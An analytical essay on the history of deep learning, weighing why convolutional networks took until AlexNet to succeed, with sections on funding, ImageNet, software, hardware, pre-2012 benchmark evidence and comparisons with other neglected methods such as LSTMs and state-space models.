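The best evidence that a little money can bring researchers back to a neglected method is the programme on neural computation and perception that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding under Hinton in 2004. LeCun told Mitchell that its members explicitly set out to revive interest in neural networks, and that it took about ten years. CIFAR also paid for the unofficial workshop of 2007. Without the programme, the small groups in Toronto, Montreal and New York would presumably have kept working, but with fewer meetings, students and sympathetic reviewers.

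Even with more researchers, the CIFAR circle spent several years before AlexNet on unsupervised pre-training, in which each layer first learns from unlabelled data and backpropagation then only adjusts the result. LeCun says that he, Hinton, Bengio and others were "obsessed" with the idea because they thought very deep networks needed it. But with enough labelled data, the response curve max(0, x) and a few other tricks, backpropagation could train the whole network from random weights. Researchers took years to find this out, even though they believed in neural networks, had funding to study them and were not blocked by hostile reviewers.

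LeCun told Mitchell that the break-up of AT&T in 1996 left his research group, the engineers who developed its check readers and the patents on convolutional networks in three different companies. Intel's *The Oral History of AI*, a summary of another interview, says that he did no work on neural networks between 1996 and 2002. The method lacked its leading advocate for those six years, though for most of that time a university group could not have afforded the computation for a network like AlexNet.

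The claim that funders gave convolutional networks too little money rests on people's memories and on the success of one small programme. A direct test would compare accepted and refused grant applications across different methods, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Paying for ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li's collection of labelled photographs is better documented. Li had already built a dataset called Caltech 101, with about 9,000 images in 101 categories, which became a standard test for vision systems. It had about 90 images per category, while AlexNet had about 1,200. Convolutional networks did not learn well from 90 images per category, so a field that compared methods on that many would choose other methods.

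Understanding AI, drawing on Li's memoir, reports that she began the larger collection after arriving at Princeton in January 2007. She planned to find candidate pictures with an image search engine and pay students to check them. She and her graduate student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. They then found Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for small payments. Using it, they finished in two years, with three people looking at each picture. Li writes that her laboratory spent that time "on the knife-edge of our finances". Friends and colleagues doubted that existing algorithms would benefit from so many images.

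Researchers also showed little interest. CVPR accepted Li's paper in 2009, but only as a poster. Eleven teams entered the first contest in 2010, and fewer entered the second.

A group could probably have built the part of ImageNet that AlexNet used several years before it was actually built. The contest used 1.4 million images, a tenth of the whole collection. If the work grows in proportion to the number of images, students alone would have needed about two years, rather than the eighteen needed for the full collection. Google opened its image search in 2001, so a determined laboratory might have had a contest-sized dataset by about 2003, although the web then held far fewer images.

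The shortage of photographs fits the institutional account's loop badly. The loop requires that photographs were missing because convolutional networks had few researchers, but every method in computer vision lacked them. Li was not trying to help neural networks, which she had thought of as "a dusty artifact", and support vector machines won the first two contests. The whole field undervalued data, including the people who worked on its most popular methods.

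### From SN to AlexNet's code

Software made a large difference to the few people who had it. In 1987 LeCun and the student Léon Bottou wrote a neural-network simulator called SN, which LeCun kept improving in Toronto. He spent so much time programming that Hinton thought he was doing nothing. When he arrived at Bell Labs in October 1988, he already had working code for convolutional networks. The laboratory gave him a powerful computer and several thousand images of digits from the mail, and he says he beat all earlier results on them within two months.

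Anyone else had to write the code from scratch, which was fiddly. In a convolutional layer, a unit near the edge of the image feeds fewer units in the next layer than one in the middle, so the usual formula for sending derivatives backwards needs special cases. Simard and colleagues blamed this complexity for the method's unpopularity among engineers. They proposed a simpler procedure in which each unit in the next layer sends derivatives back to its inputs. This avoids the special cases because every unit in that layer has the same number of inputs. The procedure could take up to 50% longer to run but was much easier to program.

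Simard and colleagues also described a way to test each part of a network for mistakes, because incorrect programs sometimes gave reasonable results. A researcher could easily have tried a convolutional network, got mediocre accuracy from a faulty program and blamed the method. Nobody knows how often this happened, but Simard and colleagues report that research had slowed because people thought training required "arcane black magic".

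Two free tools, Lush (a descendant of SN) and Torch (a separate machine learning library), came out in 2002. After that, a newcomer with an ordinary computer no longer had to write all the code, so a lack of software explains less of the delay in the last ten years than in the first thirteen.

Graphics processors needed specialist programming until late 2006, when Nvidia released CUDA, which let people write general programs for its chips. Few people wanted to, and according to Understanding AI, downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a speech recogniser. Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards, but the company refused when he then asked for a free one.

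Krizhevsky and colleagues published their convolution code along with the AlexNet paper, so others could build on it immediately. This helps explain why computer vision researchers adopted convolutional networks within two years after 2012, but it explains less of the delay before then.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) takes a position between the two accounts. Hooker agrees with the compute account that neural networks could not succeed without the right machines, though she denies that the world simply had to wait for enough computation. Plenty of computation existed, but in a form that suited other methods.

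She begins with the economics of chips. For decades ordinary processors improved so fast that a specialised chip risked being obsolete soon after it went on sale. Developing a new chip now costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so a manufacturer needs many customers. Several groups built chips for neural networks around 1990, but there was no consumer market to pay for improved versions. Researchers therefore used ordinary processors, which are good at complicated sequences of instructions but poor at doing thousands of simple multiplications at once. Rule-based AI ran well on these machines, and languages like Lisp and Prolog suited it too. Manufacturers eventually developed the parallel hardware that neural networks needed, but they did so to meet demand for better video games.

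At one point Hooker goes further, writing that moving numbers between memory and an ordinary processor takes so long that "it simply wasn't possible to train deep neural networks with multiple layers".

Taken literally, that is false. LeNet-5 had seven layers, and LeCun's group trained it on a single 200 MHz processor. Hooker's own essay mentions a Google network that learned to recognise cats in 2012 on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. She cites it as an example of waste, because another team did the same task a year later with four graphics processors and two ordinary cores, but it also shows that ordinary processors could train such a network.

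The memory argument is also weaker for convolutional networks than for others, because they reuse their weights. AlexNet's convolutional layers have about 2.3 million weights and perform about 670 million multiply-adds per image, so the processor uses each weight it fetches from memory nearly 300 times per image, on average. It uses each weight in the fully connected layers only once per image, though a program can fetch those weights less often by processing many images together.

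A more modest claim survives, that ordinary processors made the work expensive. It is possible to put a rough number of years on this:

years lost = (time for processors to double in speed) × log₂(advantage of the better chip)

Simard and colleagues reported that their hardware had become one and a half orders of magnitude faster in eight years. That is a factor of about 32, or a doubling every 1.6 years. One of AlexNet's graphics cards was rated at 1.58 teraFLOP/s, compared with about 0.2 for a good four-core desktop processor of 2011. The card's rated speed was therefore seven to eight times higher, which is about three doublings, or nearly five years of hardware progress at that rate. Understanding AI puts the advantage at hundreds of times, which would equal twelve years or more, but comparisons that large usually set a carefully tuned graphics program against an ordinary one that leaves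 most of the processor idle.

Hooker is right that the timing could have differed by five years, but the games industry moved it in the method's favour. Without that industry, a university group would have had to wait until about 2017 to train AlexNet as cheaply as one did in 2012. An even earlier date would have required somebody to sell parallel chips in large numbers in the 1990s, and it is hard to say who would have bought them.

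### Groups that had money and still did not do it

The institutional account is weakest at explaining the laboratories that escaped the loop. Microsoft Research did not depend on grants. In 2003 Simard and colleagues there had the best known result on handwritten digits, a simple implementation and a good explanation of why others found the method difficult. Three years later a Microsoft team that included Simard had a convolutional network running on a graphics processor, before CUDA existed. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland also kept working on neural networks while they were unfashionable. Its record accuracy on handwritten digits in 2010 and its contest wins from 2011 onwards confirmed that it had the skill to program graphics processors. Yet neither group produced a large-scale result on photographs before about 2010.

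Defenders of the institutional account reply that even a rich laboratory needed a million labelled photographs and fast programs for graphics processors, which existed only because particular people decided to make them. Li could have followed her mentor's advice and not built the dataset, and Nvidia's directors could have dropped CUDA when the demand failed to appear. On this view, Microsoft was waiting for data and software that other people could have chosen to make sooner.

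The answer is correct about where the photographs and programs came from, but it weakens the institutional account. Microsoft could easily have paid for a million labelled photographs, and no reviewer or funder stopped it. Simard and colleagues recommended their methods for "general visual tasks in document analysis", such as reading faxes and handwriting on tablet computers, and made no claims about everyday photographs. It seems that even some of the method's best practitioners did not expect a much larger dataset to change what it could do. If "institutional" covers every decision that anybody failed to make, the account can explain any delay and no evidence could count against it. It is more useful in its narrow form, where somebody wanted to do the work and an institution prevented or discouraged it. The evidence for this narrow form is real but modest.

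### How many years each link cost

The estimates below are judgements, and other people could reasonably double or halve most of them. Each is an estimate of how much sooner a network like AlexNet would have appeared if that obstacle alone had been absent.

| Obstacle | Main reason for the estimate | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile reviewers | Authors placed rejected work elsewhere within months, but students stayed away for longer | 0–2 |
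| Lack of grants | A visible community returned about three years after CIFAR's programme began | 1–3 |
| Missing software | Free tools existed from 2002 and CUDA from late 2006 | 1–2 |
| No large set of labelled photographs | Conceivable by about 2003, available in 2009 | 2–6 |

Adding the rows would exaggerate the total, because some people could have written programs while others sorted photographs. A better approach is to estimate when success was possible with all four obstacles removed. A large company that believed in the method could have had both photographs and computers by about 2003. The Toronto group took three years from ImageNet's release to find a design that worked, and a company starting with older tools would hardly have been faster, so it would have succeeded in 2006 at the earliest. An ordinary university group could have afforded the machines between 2006 and 2008 and,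 given the same three years to find a design, would have succeeded between 2009 and 2011.

Institutions and fashion could plausibly account for one to six years of the twenty-three-year delay. The upper figure depends on a company making an expensive bet that none made. The lack of photographs accounts for the largest share, and of all the obstacles it had the least to do with anyone's low opinion of convolutional networks.

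## Measurements before 2012 that pointed to convolutional networks

A company that wanted something like AlexNet by 2006 would have had to start work in about 2003. Whether that would have been sensible depends on what its researchers could have measured or read in published work. By 2003 convolutional networks had ten years of results on digits and bank checks. Tests on solid objects followed in 2004, and in 2011 the networks won contests in recognizing photographs of traffic signs. Success on any one of these tasks was only indirect evidence about other tasks.

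### Forecasts from small training runs, 1993

In the early 1990s, researchers at Bell Labs had more designs for digit readers than they had time to train, since a full run on 60,000 digits could take three weeks. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) explained why the shortcut of training every design on 10,000 digits and keeping the best one can pick the wrong design, and they proposed a better way to choose. A learning curve plots a system's error against the number of training examples. The curves of two systems can cross, so the design with the lower error after training on 10,000 digits may have the higher error after training on 60,000.

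For large training sets, they described the error on new images and the error on the training images with two formulas:

E_test = a + b/l^α

E_train = a − b/l^α

Here l is the number of training examples. The training error rises with l, because a system can fit a few examples more closely than many. Both errors approach the same value a, which is the lowest test error the design can reach however much data it gets. The size of the gap between the curves depends on b, and α sets how fast the gap closes. Halving the gap takes twice as many examples if α is 1 and four times as many if α is 1/2.

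Suppose two designs give these errors (the numbers are invented):

| Training examples | Design A, test error | Design A, training error | Design B, test error | Design B, training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.75% | 1.25% |
| 60,000 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 1.75% |

A looks better at 10,000 examples, but B overtakes it at 15,000 and is clearly ahead at 60,000. The training errors at 10,000 examples already suggest this, because B fits those examples almost perfectly and so has more to gain from additional data.

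The fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Train the design on several sets of moderate size and measure both errors each time.
2. Calculate the sum of the two errors, which should equal 2a, and their difference, which should equal 2b/l^α.
3. Plot the logarithms of the sum and the difference against the logarithm of l. The sum should give a flat line, and its height gives a. The difference should give a sloping line, and its slope and height give α and b.
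4. Put a, b and α into the first formula and calculate the test error for the full training set.

For design B, the sum is 4% at both 10,000 and 20,000 examples, so a is 2%. The difference falls from 3% to 1.5% as l doubles, so α is 1 and b is 150. The predicted error at 60,000 examples is 2% + 150/60,000, or 2.25%.

Cortes and colleagues first tried the procedure on simple classifiers that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They used runs on at most 2,560 images to predict the errors on sets several times larger, with excellent accuracy. They then applied it to a version of LeNet enlarged with more feature maps. After training on 12,000 digits, they could already see that it would beat the old network, but they wanted to know by how much before starting a three-week full run. They predicted from three training sizes that its error at 60,000 examples would be less than half the old network's.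 The error measured in the full run agreed well with the prediction.

Anyone who read the conference proceedings could have learned the method. Two of its five inventors, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, also helped to develop the support vector machine, so critics had little reason to dismiss the result as biased toward neural networks. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a later comparison by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reports that such curves guided the design of LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 by indicating that the first LeNet was too small for the data. LeNet-4 had about six times as many free weights, and the error fell from 1.7% to 1.1%.

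The 1993 result is weak evidence about photographs. It came from comparing two convolutional networks on digits, so it gave no information about rival methods. Cortes and colleagues also found that α was smaller on tasks with a larger limiting error, so a sceptic could have expected networks to learn slowly from photographs, which are much harder than digits. With only three training sizes, they could do little to check the formula before the full run. Viering and Loog (2021) review many later studies in *The Shape of Learning Curves* and conclude that no single formula fits all learning curves. They advise fitting several formulas and testing each one on training sizes left out of the fit.

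The method was mainly useful for showing which experiment to do. A vision group that wanted to compare a convolutional network with a support vector machine on photographs could have plotted both curves and checked whether they crossed, but it would have needed thousands of labelled photographs per category, which nobody had.

### Check reading in the 1990s

Banks considered an automatic check reader worth buying if it read half the checks with less than 1% errors and passed the other half to human clerks. The system LeCun and colleagues described in 1998 read 82% of 646 machine-printed business checks correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 31%, so the new one left clerks a little over half as many checks to read. In 1995, outside firms that assembled banking systems tested the new system against other commercial readers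 of check amounts and found it the best.

Banks relied on a trained neural network every day. This was good evidence of reliability, which some critics doubted because nobody could prove that training would find a good solution. From 1996, outsiders could see that banks were using the network, and from 1998 they could read how the system worked.

But besides the network, LeCun and colleagues' check reader had hand-written rules for finding the amount on the check and cutting it into characters, and a grammar of valid amounts. They attributed the improvement over the previous system to a larger network with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a software design that made the rules easier to adjust, but they did not measure how much each contributed. The engineers who developed the check readers also worked for the same company as LeCun until 1996, so the decision to use his network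 was hardly neutral.

The check-reading results would have changed few minds among researchers who worked with photographs. They could have objected that reading checks is an unusually forgiving task, because the system has to distinguish only the ten digits and a few other symbols, all in dark ink on lighter paper, and can reject any check it can't read reliably.

### The race for the digit record, 1995 to 2003

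Public comparisons on MNIST, the digit benchmark that LeCun's group built, show that convolutional networks and support vector machines were much closer in accuracy than later accounts suggest. In the earliest comparison, LeNet-4 and the support vector machine both misread 1.1% of the test digits, and both had to reject 1.8% of the digits to bring the error on the rest down to 0.5%. The clear difference was in speed, as LeCun and colleagues timed LeNet-4 at 0.03 seconds per digit and the support vector machine at two seconds on the same workstation.

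The support vector machine then improved quickly. In *Improving the accuracy and speed of support vector learning machines*, Burges and Schölkopf reduced its error from 1.4% to 1.0% by building in knowledge of changes that do not affect which digit an image shows. Their slimmed-down version also closed most of the gap in speed. In *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*, DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) reported the lowest error yet on the benchmark. LeCun (2006) lists their error as 0.56% in his lecture slides, *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*.

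| Year | Best support vector machine | Best convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| About 1995 | 1.1% | 0.7% (three LeNet-4s combined) |
| 1998 | 0.8% | 0.7% (the same three) |
| 2002 | 0.56% | 0.7% (the same three) |
| 2003 | 0.56% | 0.4% (Simard and colleagues) |

In the interview summarised by Intel, LeCun remembers that convolutional networks always held the best results on this benchmark, with support vector machines very close behind. His own slides show otherwise for 2002, when a hand-designed shape-matching method, with an error of 0.63%, was also ahead of the best convolutional network. A researcher who checked the table that year would have found the convolutional network in third place and its record at least four years old.

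Simard and colleagues regained the lead in 2003, but by only 16 images out of 10,000. Chance could account for a difference of that size unless the two systems mostly failed on the same images. The training was also unequal, because Simard and colleagues trained their network on digits stretched and bent as if drawn on rubber, while DeCoste and Schölkopf used copies shifted by up to two pixels. Rubber-sheet distortion also reduced the error of an ordinary fully connected network to 0.7%, from 1.1% with simpler distortions, so it contributed to the record.

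The way the digits were centred affected how methods ranked on the MNIST benchmark. LeCun's page for it, *MNIST handwritten digit database*, notes that support vector machines often do better when each digit is centred by the frame around it, whereas the standard version uses the digit's centre of mass. The fairest test of the architecture uses the standard images with no distortions or other preparation. On these images, the usual support vector machine misread 1.4% of digits and LeNet-5 misread 0.95%. That is a real advantage for a network with built-in knowledge of images, but the task was easy, with an estimated human error rate of about 0.2%, so no method had much room to stand out.

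The more useful evidence came from testing the effect of additional data. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and its error was still falling at the largest size. They also repeated a forecast from the earlier comparison, that the networks' advantage "will become more striking as training databases continue to increase in size". The forecast was mainly about speed and memory, which the sentence before it discusses. A support vector machine has to store many of its training examples, about 25,000 in the digit test, and compare each new image with every stored one, whereas a network stays the same size however many examples it learns from. Readers therefore had no reason to take the forecast as a claim about accuracy on photographs, even though it looks prophetic now.

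The laboratory also did not present a united case for networks. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, an undated abstract whose authors included LeCun, Bengio, Cortes and Vapnik, described neural networks and support vector machines together as methods that could handle hundreds of thousands of examples.

### The NORB tests of 2004

LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, measured how well different methods recognise solid objects, which, unlike flat digits, look different from every side. They photographed 50 uniformly coloured toys from five categories (four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars) with a pair of cameras, from 36 directions, at nine heights and under six kinds of lighting. The resulting 194,400 images became known as the NORB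 dataset. The systems learned from half the toys in each category and had to recognise the other half, so memorising particular toys did not help.

| Test | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background, reported 2004 | about 13% | about 7% |
| Plain background, reported 2006 | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| Cluttered background, reported 2004 | impractical to run | 14% |
| Cluttered background, reported 2006 | 43.3% | 7.8% |

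Unlike the digit records, these results showed the network's lead growing as the images became more varied. On plain backgrounds it made half as many errors as the support vector machine. When the experimenters added clutter and varied the toys' position, size and brightness, it made less than a fifth as many. LeCun's explanation was that support vector machines are "glorified template matchers", which compare the whole image with stored examples. Each independent kind of variation, such as position, lighting or background, multiplies the number of examples needed to cover all the combinations. A network that detects local features and combines them can reuse the same features in every case. If he was right, the lead should have been larger still on ordinary photographs, which vary in more ways than the toys did.

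LeCun's group also replaced the trained network's last layer with a support vector machine, and the error on cluttered images fell from 7.8% to 5.9%. The same kind of classifier had failed on raw pixels but did very well on the features the network had learned, so the problem was the pixels rather than the classifier. Anyone who preferred support vector machines for their mathematics could have kept them and used a convolutional network to prepare the images.

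The best objection to the NORB result is that LeCun and colleagues gave the support vector machine raw pixels or a compressed version of them, which hardly anyone in computer vision did. Most researchers gave it hand-designed descriptions of image patches, which were meant to deal with exactly the variations in NORB. Either side could have compared the network with a support vector machine that used the best of these descriptions. The comparison would have taken only months and needed no new photographs, and a win for the network would have been much harder to dismiss.

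Sceptics could also point out that 50 painted toys in five categories are very unlike what people usually photograph. The 7.8% error rate also depended on having two cameras. With a single view, which is all an ordinary photograph provides, the network's error on cluttered images rose to 20.8%.

CVPR published the 2004 paper, so a company watching the field could have read it that summer. LeCun later reported in his slides *Deep Learning* (2008) that convolutional networks also beat the standard face detector of the time. Face detectors work on ordinary pictures, so this result is closer to photograph recognition than anything in NORB, though a face has a more predictable layout than a dog or a chair.

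### Faster training on graphics processors, 2004 to 2006

In the 2000s, researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors. Schmidhuber (2021) lists the early speed-ups over CPUs in a history of his own laboratory's work. Oh and Jung ran an ordinary neural network 20 times faster in 2004. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard ran a convolutional network with few layers four times faster in 2006, and Schmidhuber's group ran deeper ones 60 times faster in 2011.

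If ordinary processors doubled in speed every 1.6 years, as Simard and colleagues' figures imply, a fourfold speedup from a graphics processor saves about three years of waiting for faster ordinary processors, a 20-fold speedup about seven, and a 60-fold speedup over nine. The larger figures probably overstate the graphics processor's advantage, as such comparisons usually do.

In 2006, a cautious reader would have seen only a modest speed-up for convolutional networks, hardly enough to justify writing graphics code by hand. The new chips were also likely to speed up support vector machines, a competing method, because these spend most of their time on multiplications that can run in parallel. The speed-ups suggested that a university could soon afford to test whether convolutional networks recognised photographs well, but they were not evidence of how well the networks would do.

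### Thirty photographs per category

The clearest evidence against convolutional networks came from LeCun, their best-known advocate. In his 2008 slides, he reported that a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified only 20% of the photographs in Caltech-101 when it had 30 training images per category. Guessing would have scored about 1%, so the network had learned something, but its accuracy was too low to recommend the method.

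A researcher who cared about photographs had good reason to give the Caltech-101 results more weight than the success on digits or toys, because Caltech-101 showed real objects in real scenes and researchers across the field used it. They could also fairly ask why a method that needed thousands of examples should count as a good model of vision, when people can learn a new kind of object from a few.

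The failure did have another possible explanation, and the numbers needed to see it were public:

| Dataset | Training images per category | Result for convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | about 6,000 | 0.4–1% errors |
| NORB, plain background | 4,860 pairs | about 6% errors |
| Caltech-101 | 30 | 80% errors |

The networks did well with about 5,000 images per category and badly with 30. Someone who thought that labelled photographs were the missing input could therefore have estimated how many were needed. For 1,000 categories, the two figures give a range from 30,000 to five million images. The range is wide, but it is specific enough to test by experiment, and it includes the 1.2 million images used to train AlexNet.

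The comparison could not show that more photographs would be enough, because the three tasks differ in much more than the number of images. The 1993 learning-curve method would not have shown this either. According to LeCun, the networks of the 1990s fitted such small sets of photographs perfectly, so their training error was near zero. With a test error of 80%, the method's formulas give a limiting error of 40%, but that figure is not meaningful because the formulas hold only for large training sets, and thirty images per category is far too few.

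LeCun instead concluded from the Caltech-101 results that the field needed unsupervised learning, which the CIFAR circle was already pursuing. In his 2006 slides, he had asked whether researchers had solved the problem of training deep networks and answered "NO!" An outsider who trusted the experts would have concluded that convolutional networks needed a new idea, which might never come.

LeCun's own digit results gave some reason to think that unsupervised learning added little once there was plenty of labelled data. Learning the first layer from unlabelled data reduced a network's error from 0.7% to 0.6%. With distorted copies added to the training set, the error was 0.38%, against the 0.4% that Simard and colleagues had reached without any unsupervised learning. These differences amounted to ten test images in the first case and two in the second, so they were easy to overlook. The second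 comparison is also rough, because the two networks had different designs.

### Cireşan's results of 2010 and 2011

In 2010 Dan Cireşan, a researcher in Schmidhuber's laboratory, and his colleagues set a new record for recognizing handwritten digits using ordinary backpropagation and no unsupervised learning. According to Schmidhuber, one reviewer called the result a "wake-up call to the machine learning community". It gave strong reason to think that deep networks did not need a new training method.

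The record was weaker evidence for convolution because the network that set it was not convolutional. A critic could fairly have said that any method works on digits if the computer is fast enough.

In 2011 Schmidhuber's group turned to convolutional networks, using a fast program for graphics processors, and began entering contests. Between May 2011 and September 2012 its networks won four contests in a row, for recognizing Chinese handwriting, recognizing traffic signs, outlining structures in images, and detecting signs of cancer in medical images. Schmidhuber wrote his account ten years later and has an interest in presenting these wins as the start of the deep learning boom, but the contests were public and the rankings did not depend on his account.

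The traffic-sign contest of August 2011 matters most, because its images were photographs of real signs. Cireşan's system misread 0.56% of them, while people who took the same test misread 1.16% on average. The next-best machine entry, also a convolutional network, came from LeCun's group and misread 1.69%. The best system that did not use a neural network made about six times as many errors as Cireşan's.

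Two laboratories working separately had now beaten every other kind of system with the same method. That is better evidence than a single group's success, which might come from unusual skill or from luck with one design. These results also provided the comparison that NORB had lacked, because the other contestants could use any hand-designed descriptions they liked.

The remaining objection was that traffic signs are easier to recognise than many other objects. People design them to be easy to tell apart. They are flat and rigid, with a few standard shapes and colours, and all stop signs show the same thing, whereas two chairs may have almost nothing in common. A vision researcher could have accepted the contest result and still doubted that a network would learn to recognise chairs. Although the *New York Times* mentioned the contest, some vision researchers would not have heard of it, since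 it took place at a neural network conference and the work did not reach CVPR until July 2012.

By 2012, the MNIST digit benchmark left little room for improvement. *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research* (Deng, 2012) gives the record as 27 errors in 10,000 images, achieved by a committee of convolutional networks that each classified every image. The article came out in October 2012, the month AlexNet won.

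### The earliest year for a well-supported bet

The ratings below are judgements of how much each result should have changed a careful reader's opinion on whether convolutional networks trained on enough labelled images would beat hand-designed systems on ordinary photographs.

| Signal | Date | Strength | Best objection at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curves predict the error of a larger LeNet | 1993 | Weak, in favour | It compared two convolutional networks on digits |
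| Banks use the check reader | 1995–1998 | Weak, in favour | Rules and a grammar did much of the work |
| Digit records | 1995–2003 | Weak, in favour | Support vector machines were as good or nearly so, and led in 2002 |
| NORB toys | 2004–2006 | Moderate, in favour | The rival had only raw pixels, and the objects were toys |
| Graphics-processor speed-ups | 2004–2006 | Informative only about timing | A factor of four was worth just three years |
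| Poor results on Caltech-101 | 2008 | Moderate, against | Thirty images per category may be too few |
| Advocates say that deep training is unsolved | 2006–2008 | Weak, against | Digit results suggested that labelled data could do the job |
| Digit record without unsupervised learning | 2010 | Moderate, in favour | The network was not convolutional |
| Traffic-sign contest | 2011 | Strong, in favour | Signs are flat, rigid and easy to tell apart |

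On the available evidence, convolutional networks first looked more likely than not to succeed on photographs in 2011, only a year before the rest of the field found out that they did. After the traffic-sign contest, a well-informed forecaster could reasonably have put the chance at about three in four. The large collection of labelled photographs had existed for two years, and suitable graphics cards cost a few hundred dollars.

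A cheap experiment needed much less evidence than a large investment. After the NORB results of 2004 to 2006, a forecaster might have given convolutional networks a one in four chance of success. Those odds would have justified paying a student for a year to test them against the best hand-designed descriptions, though not moving a whole laboratory to them. Whether one in four is too generous depends on how often methods with equally promising results have failed. In 2003, when the only results were on digits and checks, one in ten would have been optimistic, and a company that declined to buy a supercomputer and a million labelled photographs on those odds made no obvious mistake.

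## Other neglected methods that revived or failed

We cannot tell from the history of convolutional networks whether one in four was too high an estimate after the NORB results, because that history has only one outcome. We need to compare it with other neglected methods, including some that failed.

### Why one success cannot validate a signal

A signal is useful if it appears more often among methods that later succeed than among methods that fail, so testing it requires counting both. Convolutional networks had good results on digits and toys before they succeeded. If most failed methods had equally good results, those results had no predictive value, and studying convolutional networks alone would never reveal this.

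Hindsight adds to the problem. People search the early record of convolutional networks because they know the method eventually succeeded, and any method studied for twenty years has had some lucky results. Suppose a method that will never succeed produces nine independent results, each with a 20% chance of looking promising. The chance of at least one promising result is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%, so someone who picks it out afterwards can find a "signal" for almost any method. Weighing all nine results together helps, but people still choose which nine to list after they know the outcome.

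### Five methods and a rule for choosing them

A fairer comparison selects methods by a rule that ignores whether they later revived or failed. Under the rule used here, a method must have a published result that matched or beat established rivals on at least one task, and most researchers in its intended field must then have neglected it for at least five years. The table lists five methods that qualify.

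| Method | Early promise | Missing input | Did it arrive? | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory | 1997: remembered across 1,000 steps | Large collections of speech and text, fast chips | Yes, by about 2014 | Standard for speech and translation, then largely displaced |
| Linear recurrent and state-space models | 2016: as accurate as long short-term memory, and faster | Good starting settings, fast programs | Yes, 2020–2023 | Part of several large language models |
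| Neural chips of the early 1990s | 1992: read 1,000 characters a second | Customers | Yes, twenty years later | The products disappeared, but the idea returned |
| Hierarchical temporal memory | 2015: top score at spotting anomalies | None clearly named | – | Little used |
| Capsule networks | 2017: fewer errors on digits | Efficient programs for accelerator chips | Partly | Used on small image collections |

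The rule does not remove hindsight entirely, because many other methods would meet it and these five are famous enough to be remembered. The five were also deliberately chosen to include both revivals and failures, so the share that succeeded does not estimate the base rate of success.

### Memory networks and linear recurrences

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. It reads a sequence such as speech or text one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Earlier networks of this kind were hard to train because backpropagation multiplies the derivative by some factor at every step it goes back. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.003% of the derivative is left after a hundred steps, so the network cannot learn that an early word matters later. The LSTM updates its memory c by addition:

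c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

Here g is the new content, and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. As long as f stays at 1, the derivative passes back through the memory without shrinking. (In the original version f was always 1. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins made it adjustable in 2000.)

For about ten years, few people outside Schmidhuber's circle worked on LSTMs. LSTMs won handwriting contests in 2009, and they became the standard method once researchers trained them on graphics processors with large collections of speech and translated text. Google was using them for speech recognition by 2015 and for translation by 2016. Most language researchers then dropped the LSTM for the transformer, a 2017 design that uses attention to compare every word in a passage directly with the others.

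Merity (2019), in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, reports that friends called the LSTM "dead technology". Merity trained one on a single graphics processor to predict the next character in a collection of Wikipedia pages. It scored 1.07 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 1.06 for a somewhat smaller transformer and 0.99 for the best one. Merity suggests that the field could have gone in another direction. But this LSTM also contained attention. The same design scored 1.33 without attention and 1.08 with a single attention unit. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of attention, since Merity did not tune the version without it, and another group's LSTM had reached 1.15 without attention. Still, the result is better evidence for combining the two methods than for the LSTM alone.

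The LSTM also had a practical handicap. Its gates depend on its own previous output, so a chip has to calculate the steps in order, however many it could do at once. Linear recurrent models avoid this with a simpler rule:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t

The numbers a and b depend only on the input at that step. Two steps therefore combine into one of the same form:

h_2 = (a_2 a_1) h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

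A chip can combine all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then pairs of pairs, and so process 1,024 steps in ten rounds. State-space models, which control engineers have used since the 1960s, follow the same rule with a list of numbers in place of h. In 2016 a network with a linear recurrence slightly outperformed LSTMs of the same size and ran up to 16 times faster, but researchers soon turned their attention to the transformer. Between 2020 and 2023 Albert Gu and his collaborators worked out starting settings that preserve information over thousands of steps, and wrote fast programs for graphics processors. They developed these missing pieces themselves rather than waiting for another industry to supply them.

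By 2025 these models were in commercial use, nearly always mixed with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released that September, uses a linear recurrence in three of every four layers, as does its Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano also mix the two. Recurrence is attractive because its memory stays the same size however long the text is, while attention needs more memory as the text gets longer. The revival could still stall. MiniMax, a Chinese company, used a related linear method in its models of early 2025 but returned to full attention that October, reporting that the mixture did worse at complicated reasoning.

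### Neural chips and hierarchical temporal memory

In the early 1990s AT&T Bell Laboratories built a chip called ANNA that ran one of LeCun's digit-recognition networks at 1,000 characters a second, about as accurately as an ordinary computer. According to Hooker, such chips lacked shared software and a consumer market, and most specialized machines of the period suited rule-based AI. But engineers built one of Hooker's examples, the Ring Array Processor, for neural networks.

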